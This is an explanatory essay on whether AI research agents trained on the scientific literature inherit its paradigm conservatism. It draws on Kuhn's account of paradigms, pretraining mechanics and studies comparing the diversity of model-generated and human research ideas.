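# Do AI Researchers Trained on Existing Literature Inherit Its Assumptions?

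## Research paradigms and language models that do research

A language-model researcher is a language model that proposes research ideas, runs experiments or writes papers, either alone or inside a program that lets it act on a computer. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, including scientific papers. In the last few years several groups have built programs in which a model carries a study from the first idea to a finished manuscript. The model's knowledge of a field comes mostly from the field's published work, so it may also keep to the field's current questions, methods and beliefs. Human researchers learn from the same papers, though, and mostly do the same. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, gave the standard account of why they do and what happens when they stop.

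### Paradigms, anomalies and crises

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined normal science as research that builds on past achievements which a scientific community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He called these achievements paradigms if they drew a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to work on. The word "paradigm" is now usually used more broadly, to mean the shared problems, methods, standards and assumptions within which a research field works. Normal science is then research that solves problems inside a paradigm without questioning it.

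In another chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn compared the daily work of scientists to solving jigsaws. A jigsaw has a solution, and rules limit what counts as one, so arranging the pieces into a prettier picture than the one on the box would not solve it. Similarly, scientists who share a paradigm choose problems they can assume have solutions, and they tend to reject others as metaphysics, as another discipline's concern, or as too much trouble. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues lower their opinion of the scientist but hardly ever of the theory.

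Newton's theory of gravity is a good example because physicists ran into several kinds of trouble with it. Under its inverse-square law, the pull between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance between them. The moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to Earth, shifts slowly, and the theory seemed to predict only half the observed shift. Kuhn calls such a misfit between theory and nature an anomaly, and *The Response to Crisis* recounts that this one lasted sixty years. People occasionally proposed changing the inverse-square law, but nobody took the proposals very seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculations and that the law could stand. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit departed from the theory's prediction, but they carried on using the theory.

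According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a crisis begins when scientists lose confidence that their paradigm can deal with its most worrying anomalies. This happened in physics when physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism could not satisfactorily explain how moving bodies affect the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Lorentz and FitzGerald treated the difficulty as one more puzzle, while Einstein took it as evidence against the theories themselves. His general theory of relativity later explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as well. Kuhn concluded from cases like this that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. He also thought that patience is usually justified, since normal work eventually resolves most anomalies.

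The history of artificial intelligence fits the scheme fairly well. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) begins with expert systems, which dominated the field from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Their builders questioned doctors, engineers or tax specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules, such as one linking excess bilirubin to a patient's pallor. Normal science then meant finding better ways to extract, store and combine rules. A single system could take years or decades to build, and the systems grew brittle with size. Researchers turned to programs that learn from examples, though people still had to decide which features of an image or a medical record the program would see. Deep learning, which adjusts the connections in networks of many layers, learns those features itself. Dhar treats each change as a paradigm shift. The comparison is loose in one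 respect, because expert systems failed mainly by taking too much work to build and covering too little, whereas a theory that mispredicts the moon's position fails by contradicting observation.

### How a language model becomes a researcher

Deep learning also produced language models, which developers train in stages. During pretraining, a network reads text from books, websites and papers and predicts each next word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave it. If nine in ten methods sections name one training algorithm at some point in a sentence and the tenth names another, and the network gives them probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the average penalty is −(0.9 log *p* + 0.1 log(1 − *p*)),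 which is smallest when *p* is 0.9. The network thus learns authors' habits in roughly the proportions in which they occur, whether or not the authors had good reasons for them. The argument that models inherit a field's conservatism starts from this property of pretraining.

A network at this stage is a base model. The probabilities it gives to possible outputs before any feedback on the task at hand are its prior. Post-training covers everything developers do next. They train the model to imitate examples of good answers, and they collect judgements on which of two answers people prefer and train it towards the preferred kind. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This can move a model far from its prior, but an attempt has to occur before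 anyone can score it, so the prior strongly influences what the model tries early on. Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Mode collapse has no necessary link with paradigms, since a model could collapse on to an unorthodox answer.

After all this, a model still only produces text. An agent program, ordinary software around the model, sends it instructions, runs the code and searches it writes, and returns the results as more text. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one for machine-learning research, called The AI Scientist, which they describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. A user names a subfield, and the model adds research directions to an archive, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and a plan of experiments. The program checks these against Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and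 discards any too close to published work. For the experiments, the model either modifies user-supplied working code that reproduces a popular algorithm, or writes its own code and searches through a tree of variants, carrying the best one forward from each stage. It then fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots and looks for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the manuscript under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

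With the organisers' consent, the group submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the group withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three good enough for the main conference. Team members also chose the most promising outputs at each stage. The models used dated from 2025 or earlier, and the automated reviewer's scores rose steadily with newer models, so later systems should do better. Lu and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the common failures. They leave open how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble science's great conceptual leaps.

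Other research agents have much the same parts. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) divided their agent into modules for ideas, literature, methods, analysis, writing and review, and used it to write papers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience. They expect such systems to explore many possibilities rather superficially while people study the best ones in depth.

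The output of a research agent depends on more than the model's weights. In The AI Scientist, the user picks the subfield, any supplied code reproduces an already popular algorithm, the paper has to fit a standard template, and the reviewer uses a conference's guidelines. Such a system might produce conventional papers even with a model that tends to propose unusual ideas, which makes it harder to infer the model's own inclinations from the papers.

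### Three levels of conservatism

Paradigm conservatism is a researcher's tendency to keep to the current paradigm's questions, methods or assumptions even when departing from them would produce better research. Kuhn described similar commitments to all three among normal scientists.

A researcher can be conservative in choosing which questions to study. Kuhn held that when a community acquires a paradigm, it also acquires a criterion for choosing problems. A machine-learning researcher who is conservative in this way asks how to raise the score on a standard benchmark but never asks whether the benchmark measures anything valuable.

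Methods are the tools and procedures researchers use. Kuhn's example is the nineteenth-century physiologists who resisted Helmholtz's idea that physical experiments could inform their field, though they may not have objected to his questions. The counterpart in machine learning is a researcher who uses the same network design, datasets and comparisons whatever the problem.

Assumptions are beliefs that a field's work rests on and that its members rarely examine. From about 1630, most physical scientists believed that the universe consisted of microscopic particles, and they expected to explain everything by the particles' shape, size, motion and interaction. A chemist like Boyle, who shared this belief, paid special attention to reactions that he could view as one substance turning into another, because those seemed to show the particles rearranging. An assumption can therefore determine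 which questions scientists study without anyone noticing. A present-day example might be the assumption that an AI system first learns and is then used with its weights fixed. Kuhn thought that scientists can share a paradigm without being able to agree on its rules, or even to state them. If he was right, asking a researcher or a model to list its assumptions and drop one will only work for assumptions that somebody has already put into words.

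The phrase "even where leaving them would pay" matters because keeping an assumption is sometimes right. Astronomers kept the inverse-square law through sixty years of wrong answers about the moon, and they were right to. Often nobody can tell until much later whether an assumption should have been kept. It also takes many observations to establish a tendency, so a single cautious proposal is not enough evidence to judge the researcher who made it.

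### The definition applied to three proposals

Researchers can develop a new optimizer for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, without revising their beliefs about how networks learn. An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. The simplest is gradient descent, which computes the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and moves each weight *w* a small step the other way: *w* ← *w* − η*g*, where η sets the step size. Whether a new optimizer reaches the same error in fewer steps or with less computation is a standard question with a standard test.

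A new optimizer is normal science in Kuhn's sense, and possibly very valuable. Proposing one does not make a researcher conservative, but a researcher who was asked for a hundred ways to improve language models and proposed a hundred optimizers would look conservative, provided that some of the neglected directions were worth pursuing. Kuhn also allowed for paradigms far more specialised than Newton's, so an update rule that outsiders see as a tweak may overturn a good deal for optimizer specialists.

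A proposal to drop gradient descent is closer to changing the inverse-square law, which Kuhn thought would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. It rejects the tool on which most of deep learning depends and the belief that learning means reducing error in small steps. But the person proposing it may only want a higher score on the usual benchmark, in which case they still accept the field's usual questions.

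Rejecting an assumption is also of little use to other researchers until they have a replacement for it. The literature already contains replacements for gradient descent. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network's weights and keep those that help, are decades old, so a language model can suggest abandoning gradient descent by recalling what others have written. Turning down that suggestion is sound judgement where gradients are available and work well, as in training ordinary language models. It begins to look like conservatism when a researcher insists on gradients for problems where they are missing or useless.

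The revival of an abandoned idea is the most awkward of the three. Eighteenth-century physicists thought light consisted of particles, nineteenth-century physicists thought it was a wave, and Planck, Einstein and others then brought back something like the particle as the photon. Neural networks are an example in artificial intelligence. Dhar cites Frank Rosenblatt's work on them from 1958, before the era of expert systems. An idea from an old paper is not new, and the paper may well be in a model's pretraining data, but taking up the idea can still mean leaving the current paradigm's methods and often its assumptions.

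A novelty score therefore cannot also measure departure from a paradigm. The AI Scientist's filter, which discards ideas that resemble published work, would let most new optimizers through and would probably reject a plain revival of an old idea. A model may also be less likely to propose the revival than one would expect given that the old paper is in its training text. Kuhn observed that when a new paradigm wins, the profession ignores those who cling to the old one, so later papers probably mention the old idea rarely, or as a mistake. A model pretrained on those papers would give the idea a low probability.

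### How much research models do in 2026

This matters because language models now do more than edit researchers' prose. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure is for August. It was under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic based the figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. An obvious weakness is that Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model rated how automated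 they were.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that attribution.

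According to the same assessment, people remained in control and models served mostly as research assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the work is divided this way, people still choose most of the questions, but models already strongly influence the methods and whatever assumptions come with them.

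Whether models can do more than that is in dispute. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, considers their capacity for paradigm-shifting discovery unproven. He also reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. The model took the question and the standard of proof from specialists in the field, but not the method.

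## Does learning from the literature pass on its assumptions?

The worry is that AI researchers will be conservative because of what they learn from. Scientific papers mostly accept their field's paradigm, and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the habits of the scientists who wrote them. The model's research ideas will then mostly accept the paradigm too, including its mistakes.

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, gives a more formal version, which he calls the bootstrap paradox. He likens science to gradient descent, which improves by small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum. Every scientific framework *f* has a cost *C*(*f*), which rises with the phenomena it can't predict, the difficulty of calculating with it, and how far it obscures the structure of nature. No small change to today's framework, *f*₀, lowers the cost much, but some very different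 framework *f*₁ has a lower one. Scientists working near *f*₀ wrote the model's training text, so its outputs cluster there too. To reach *f*₁, the model would have to go beyond its training data, where models are least reliable.

Nobody can compute *C* for a real theory, so the better framework is a conjecture that Mabrok supports with examples. The argument doesn't depend on that conjecture, only on some of a field's assumptions being worth abandoning, which the history of science makes easy to believe.

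### What gets into print

Sociologists have measured how much published research revisits what is already known. It is hard to say whether accepted ideas get more space in print than they deserve, since that would require knowing which ideas are right. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, each of which librarians had tagged with at least two chemicals. They linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same paper and built up a network of these links year by year. A paper could repeat a link already in the network, make a new link between known chemicals, or "jump" by introducing a chemical new to the network.

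Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried to known links grew from 22 to 188. Most untried links are probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists passed up good opportunities. However, repeating a link is only a rough measure of accepting a paradigm, because a paper can overturn accepted beliefs about two familiar chemicals or do normal science on a new compound.

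Foster and colleagues also point out that risky projects fail more often, and failures tend to go unpublished. Suppose that a hundred laboratories study known links and a hundred try new ones, and that eighty of the cautious projects and twenty of the bold ones succeed. If only the successes are published, the journals will contain four cautious papers for every bold one, although the laboratories split evenly. A model that learns from the journals gets a distorted picture of what scientists try. The journals also contain no record of why the other eighty bold projects failed, so the model may well suggest trying them again.

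Mabrok thinks peer review adds to the imbalance because reviewers trained in the old formalism judge proposals for a new one. But he also stresses that much dissent survives in the literature. In 1878 the mathematician William Clifford published an algebra that unified several ways of describing geometry. Physicists instead adopted Josiah Willard Gibbs's vector calculus, which was less general and easier to teach. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift as early as 1894, and Cambridge mathematicians dismissed it. The literature also contains many unsolved problems and results that nobody could explain. Mabrok suggests that an AI system could look for what these failures have in common, but he gives no example of one that has.

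The claim that the literature favours accepted work therefore holds up reasonably well, although the literature does contain rare alternatives. How much their rarity matters depends on how a model turns its training text into proposals.

### Likely text and believed claims

The probability a model assigns to a statement depends on the text that comes before it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. A model that predicts their treatises well has to make such claims likely there, and the opposite claims likely in a modern textbook. So a sentence's being probable in some context is little evidence of what the model would treat as true when it answers a question or designs an experiment.

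So the make-up of the whole corpus matters less than the make-up of texts like the one a user requests. If the request looks like the start of a conference paper, the relevant texts are conference papers, which reviewers have already screened. Letters from disgruntled professors don't go through that screening. A standard template, like the one The AI Scientist fills in, may therefore push a model's writing towards what reviewers accept.

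Even so, a model that copied these proportions exactly would be no more conservative than its sources. Suppose that 2% of the proposals in some field reject a central assumption. If a user asks the model for a hundred independent proposals, the chance that at least one rejects the assumption is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Generating more proposals takes little time and computation, so a user who kept asking would soon have dozens that reject it.

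People often run models in ways that favour the likeliest text. With a common setting called temperature, *T*, the program raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5, an option with a probability of 0.1 against a rival's 0.9 drops to 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. At *T* = 0 the model always picks the likelier option, so the minority view disappears. Post-training can narrow the outputs further. A model can end up more conservative than the literature, but the extra conservatism comes from how people train and run it.

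Users can counter this tendency by asking for something unusual. Telling a model to assume that the standard account is wrong changes the context, so text that was improbable becomes likely. But an idea can be improbable either because scientists have neglected it or because it's false. The probability alone doesn't show which, so somebody has to think the idea through or test it.

I expect that how common an idea is in the literature determines what a model proposes by default much more than what it can propose.

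### Whether recombination is enough

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that models only rearrange what they have read. Jeannot doubts that a current AI given all the scientific data available up to 1905 could discover special relativity, because Einstein had to abandon the existing ideas of space and time rather than recombine them. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) similarly expect AI to explore "the adjacent possible" on a huge scale while people create new spaces of possibilities. The phrase is the theorist Stuart Kauffman's term for the possibilities already latent in what exists. They concede that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers also only explore the adjacent possible.

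The problem with this line is that some radical ideas are recombinations. Mabrok's best example is again about wings. The standard theory of lift starts from equations for a frictionless fluid, which allow infinitely many patterns of flow around a wing. Martin Kutta's condition, that the air leaves a sharp trailing edge smoothly, picks out one of them. The condition fails for wings with no sharp edge or with several, and for unsteady flows such as those around insect wings. Haithem Taha's group at the University of California, Irvine, replaced it with a principle from Hertz's nineteenth-century mechanics, under which the flow that occurs is the one that minimises a quantity called curvature. According to Mabrok, Kutta's condition then follows as a special case for sharp edges, and the founders of aerodynamics could have made the same replacement with the tools they had. If the theory holds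 up, Taha's group departed from a century of accepted practice by combining two ideas already in print.

Relativity is a less clear-cut example than the thought experiment suggests. Mabrok notes that it gave up absolute space and time but kept the calculus of smooth spaces. Einstein also started from two existing ideas, the principle that the laws of motion are the same for all steadily moving observers and the fixed speed of light in Maxwell's theory. They seemed to conflict, and he kept both by giving up the belief that everyone agrees on which events happen at the same time. A model could have found these ideas in the literature of 1904, but hardly anyone had written that this belief could be given up. Jeannot's objection is better put as a doubt about whether a model would drop the right belief. Researchers have begun to test such doubts with models that learn only from old text.

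### Careers, funders and reputations

Mabrok's main reply to his own paradox is that a model inherits the content of science without the pressures that keep scientists committed to it. A physicist spends years mastering one set of techniques, and switching to another would waste much of that effort. Grant agencies favour preliminary results, which are easier to get inside an established framework, and prizes go to people who solve recognised problems. A model has no career or funding to protect. He expects an AI to be able to take Bayesian and frequentist statistics equally seriously, whereas statisticians have loyalties to particular schools. Jeannot similarly lists freedom from the confirmation biases of whole communities among the advantages of AI.

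This reply is strong if careers and reputations cause much of the conservatism in human science. Foster and colleagues tried to work out whether scientists benefit from taking risks. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with at least one new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. If a repeat project gets published with probability *p*, a project on a new link matches it in expected citations when its own chance of publication is (8.38/11.00)*p*, or 0.76*p*. For a new chemical, the figure is 0.65*p*. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that such projects succeed that often, in which case a scientist who cares only about citations would do better to repeat known links. They had no data on failed projects, so this is a judgement.

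They found that scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify, and suggested that some do so in the hope of achieving something great. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used the rare strategies more often than other scientists did. The work appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) quotes team member James Evans, who blames institutions that reward scientists for small extensions of existing knowledge. It also describes a companion study that simulated thousands of research strategies. The efficient strategies became riskier as a field matured, while real scientists took fewer risks.

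Better evidence on the role of individual people comes from economics. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* takes its title from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by their words and subject headings to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died.

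After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and after five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. They also published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1% of the literature. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

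A star scientist's death removes a powerful person from a subfield but leaves its literature unchanged, so at least part of what keeps outsiders away can't come from reading that literature. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars actively kept newcomers out. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Entry by outsiders rose more where the star had been especially accomplished, which suggests to Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous figure. They also found signs that a star's surviving collaborators could still discourage entry if they formed a close-knit group or controlled funding and journals. These last comparisons are correlations, whereas the deaths come close to a natural experiment.

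An AI agent has no reputation to lose by contradicting a Nobel laureate, which supports Mabrok's argument. But the study gives less support to the idea that removing such pressures produces revolutions. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central topics. They cited newer work and more work from outside the subfield, but they did not radically disrupt the subfield by the study's measure.

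The reply to Mabrok is that training may bias a model in roughly the way that careers and funders bias scientists. If scientists avoid contradicting a star in their field, a model trained on their papers has fewer contradictory papers to learn from. Dead scientists stay influential too, because their papers and the thousands that cite them remain in the training corpus. Mabrok says that AI lacks the human bias towards linear explanations, but textbooks are full of problems that physicists have linearised, and a model that predicts textbooks well will have learned to linearise too. He gives no experiment that would settle whether the bias goes away.

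People also put direct pressure on AI systems. Raters and reviewers can reward what looks sound to someone inside the field, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that using AI naively to assess grants and papers may favour proposals that resemble past work. Developers choose benchmarks for commercial reasons, and the scientists who give agents their tasks still have their own careers to consider. Jeannot adds that when new models learn from the output of older ones, a flawed result can become a prior that influences later hypotheses, so automated research could produce its own entrenched beliefs. Mabrok accepts some of this and fears that AI will make existing frameworks so productive that nobody has a reason to leave them. He says the overwhelming majority of AI work in science already reinforces current paradigms, though he gives no count.

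### Human scientists read the same papers

Scientists also learn their fields from textbooks and journals, and those in Foster's data were conservative long before language models existed. A model whose ideas repeated known links 85.8% of the time would match the rate in the biomedical record. So the inheritance argument can't show that models are more conservative than people without a direct comparison of the two.

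Even if a typical model and a typical scientist are equally cautious, it matters that scientists have read different things. No biologist has read more than a small fraction of biology, and the newcomers in Azoulay's study were useful partly because they brought in sources that the subfield's regulars did not cite. A language model has read papers by both groups. It knows about the outside sources, which should help, but it has also absorbed the regulars' habit of leaving them out. I don't think anyone can say from first principles which effect is larger.

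Copies of a model also learn from the same literature. If a thousand scientists each have a 1% chance of pursuing some neglected idea, about ten will pursue it and keep at it in different ways. A thousand independent runs of a model with the same 1% chance would also produce about ten attempts, if nobody filters them. But if the model underrates the idea for a bad reason, every run underrates it for the same reason. Jimenez and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on the same corpora will converge on the same methods, and they want institutions to protect diversity deliberately.

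### Kuhn's defence of commitment

Thomas Kuhn thought scientists need some of the conservatism that the argument so far has treated as a defect. In 1959 he told a conference in Utah on identifying creative scientists that they need commitment to a tradition as well as divergent thinking, and that people who have thoroughly absorbed a tradition are the most likely to overthrow it. The usual view there was that a creative scientist throws off prejudice and thinks divergently. Many people who write about creativity would also call conservatism a defect. IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* cites the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who thought in 1950 that mass education discouraged creative personalities by stressing conformity, and the educator Ken Robinson, who made much the same complaint sixty years later. Kuhn's talk gave the collection *The Essential Tension* its name, and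 a few years later he defended commitment again in the provocatively titled "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research".

Kuhn's reasoning starts from a puzzle in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, another chapter of his 1962 book. Normal science doesn't aim at novelty, yet research keeps turning up new phenomena and theories. Kuhn explains this by arguing that you can only be surprised if you expected something definite. For example, only someone with Newton's theory and the calculations based on it can see that the moon's perigee moves twice as fast as predicted. A more precise paradigm can therefore reveal smaller discrepancies.

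Commitment to a theory also keeps people working on a discrepancy. If astronomers had dropped the inverse-square law at the first discrepancy, Clairaut might never have found the error in the calculations. When a theory is wrong, stubborn attempts to save it show where it fails.

On this view, a strong prior could help a language-model researcher, because a model that can predict exactly what should happen is well placed to detect when it doesn't. But the model benefits only if it runs experiments and follows up unexpected results, which an agent that only writes proposals never gets. Even an agent that runs experiments may attribute an unexpected result to a bug in its code, often correctly. If its program carries forward only the best-scoring variant at each stage, as The AI Scientist's does, an unexpected result with a poor score may drop out of the search.

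Kuhn's defence also relied on scientists disagreeing about when to give up on a theory. Physics benefited from having both Lorentz and Einstein at work on the ether problem. If many laboratories give the same anomaly to copies of one model, most of the copies may make the same choice.

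## How the range of model-generated ideas compares with human research

A fair comparison of models with scientists starts both from the same papers. In 2026 several groups gave models papers that scientists had built on, collected thousands of ideas, and compared them with published research. They mostly measured homogeneity, which is how similar the ideas in a set are to one another, relative to some reference. A model whose ideas are nearly all of one kind will miss most of the other kinds, probably including most of those that depart from the paradigm, though homogeneity isn't the same as conservatism.

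### Ideas from five papers

The largest comparison, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Tang and Yang grouped papers into 155 research areas by their references, assuming that papers citing the same earlier work study related problems. They then drew sets of five "seed" papers published between 2020 and 2025 from these areas. For each set, a model read the titles and abstracts and proposed a study. The first version of the paper covered only AI and machine learning, with 37,802 ideas.

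They ran each model in five ways. The simplest was a single prompt. The second was the idea-generating stage of The AI Scientist, in which the model criticises and revises its own proposal. The third, ResearchAgent, develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. In the fourth, Agent Laboratory, one copy of the model plays a postdoc and another a PhD student. The fifth was a version of Co-Scientist, which runs a tournament between hypotheses. All except the single prompt could also search for papers available when the seed papers came out. The prompts in all five asked for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's called for something "unlike anything seen before".

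Four of the five models were fairly small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was expensive to run, so Tang and Yang used it for only 2,400 of their 232,800 attempts, all starting with papers from 2022.

To compare ideas with papers, they had a model extract the research question and method from each. An embedding model turned the extracts into vectors, which point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. The embedding distance was one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. They then computed four measures:

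- Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. The human comparison uses the seed papers themselves.
- Distance from the seeds runs from an idea to the average of its five seed papers. Here and in the two remaining measures, the human comparison uses later papers that cite at least one of the seeds.
- Frontier coverage starts from the 10% of keywords that are most common in a field's papers the following year. It is the share of them that appears anywhere among the keywords of the ideas.
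- Neighbours' citations stand in for an idea's impact, since nobody can cite an idea that exists only in a dataset. Each published paper gets a score of log(1 + citations) minus the average of that quantity for other papers from the same area and year. An idea's score is the average over the 20 papers nearest to it.

| Measure | All model ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Human papers compared with GPT-5.4 |
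|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the seeds | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Neighbours' citations | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

The model ideas were 7.5% closer together than the human papers, a difference of 0.045 in distance. They were less spread out in every field except mathematics, where they were very slightly more spread out. With this many ideas the gap is certainly not chance, but it's hard to say how much it matters, because nobody has worked out how much neglected research a distance of 0.045 represents. For comparison, the most and least varied of the five frameworks differed by 0.029, about two-thirds of the gap between the models and the papers. Mixing models recovers some of the variety, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average.

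The gap in distance from the seeds is larger, but the comparison is uneven. The models had to base their ideas on all five seed papers, whereas a later human paper had to cite only one. Scientists also cite papers for many reasons, so a biologist who applies a seed paper's statistical test to an unrelated disease will appear to have explored far from the seeds.

Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from the seed papers as the human papers were (0.382), but they had the least breadth of any framework. This is probably because its prompt requires a plan that specifies which machine-learning models to implement and what data to train them on. Tang and Yang used this prompt in all 12 fields, so even ideas based on a chemist's or a sociologist's five papers had to be machine-learning projects. That would take ideas far from the seeds while making them resemble one another. But the single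 plain prompt doesn't mention machine learning and had only slightly more breadth, so this wording can't explain the whole gap.

Frontier coverage is a weaker measure of conservatism than its name suggests, because the "frontier" is whatever a field's scientists write about most a year later. A model could score perfectly by predicting which topics will be popular, and an idea that broke with the paradigm would probably add nothing to its score. Tang and Yang think the true gap is larger than the measured one, because some of the models had probably seen the following year's papers during pretraining, which should have helped them.

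The citation measure is the weakest of the four. When Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers, the neighbours' citations only slightly predicted a paper's own citations (a rank correlation of 0.155, where 1 would be perfect). The overall score of 0.387 also cannot be a plain average of the five frameworks' scores, because it is lower than all of them (0.411 to 0.427). GPT-5.4's ideas did about as well as human papers.

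A more direct test of conservatism is whether the ideas pose new questions or use new methods. A model labelled 10.5% of the ideas as posing a research question absent from the seed papers, and 90.4% as using a method absent from them. The ideas therefore seem conservative in their questions but not in their methods. However, Tang and Yang give no matching figures for human papers, most of which may also take their questions from earlier work. A method absent from five seed papers can also be standard in the field.

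In one example from their data, the seed papers were about learning from graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. One paper used random walks along the links, another polynomial functions, and another a table of how the nodes' labels relate to each other. With ResearchAgent, Gemma, one of the open-weight models, proposed a method that combined random walks, polynomial attention and a table of label relations. With the single prompt, it combined just the first two. None of the seed papers contains these combinations, so they count as new, but it's easy to see how Gemma got them from those papers.

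### Bridges and syntheses

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by type, because two ideas on very different subjects can still be the same kind of idea. They collected 11,683 papers published between 2023 and 2026 in *Nature Communications* and three machine-learning conferences. For each paper, a model summarised the central idea as a motivation and a method, and identified four to eight earlier papers it built on. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and wrote an idea in the same format.

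The sorting used seven categories of motivation and seven of method. The motivations included a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, a risk of failure and a gap between literatures that ought to be connected. The methods included formal derivation, building an artifact, optimisation and synthesis (unifying existing approaches). Chen and colleagues call the method categories "paradigms", in a much narrower sense than Kuhn's. They based both sets on guidance from American funding agencies and revised them after testing them on 150 papers.

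Of the human ideas, 12.1% started from a need to connect separate literatures, which Chen and colleagues call a bridge, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% across the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas.

They summarised the concentration with normalized entropy, which is 1 when the ideas are spread evenly across categories and 0 when they all fall in one. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the categories, where *p* is each category's share of the ideas, divided by log₂ of the number of categories. For example, if 60% of a model's ideas fall in one of seven categories and the rest are spread evenly over the other six (about 6.7% each), the large category contributes 0.44 and the small ones 1.56 together. Dividing the total of 2.00 by log₂ 7, which is 2.81, gives about 0.71.

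Human ideas were spread almost evenly across categories, scoring 0.926 on motivations and 0.920 on methods. The models' ideas scored lower, at 0.550 to 0.758 on motivations and a higher 0.723 to 0.879 on methods. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human distribution of motivations, but about 35% of its ideas would have to move to another category to match it.

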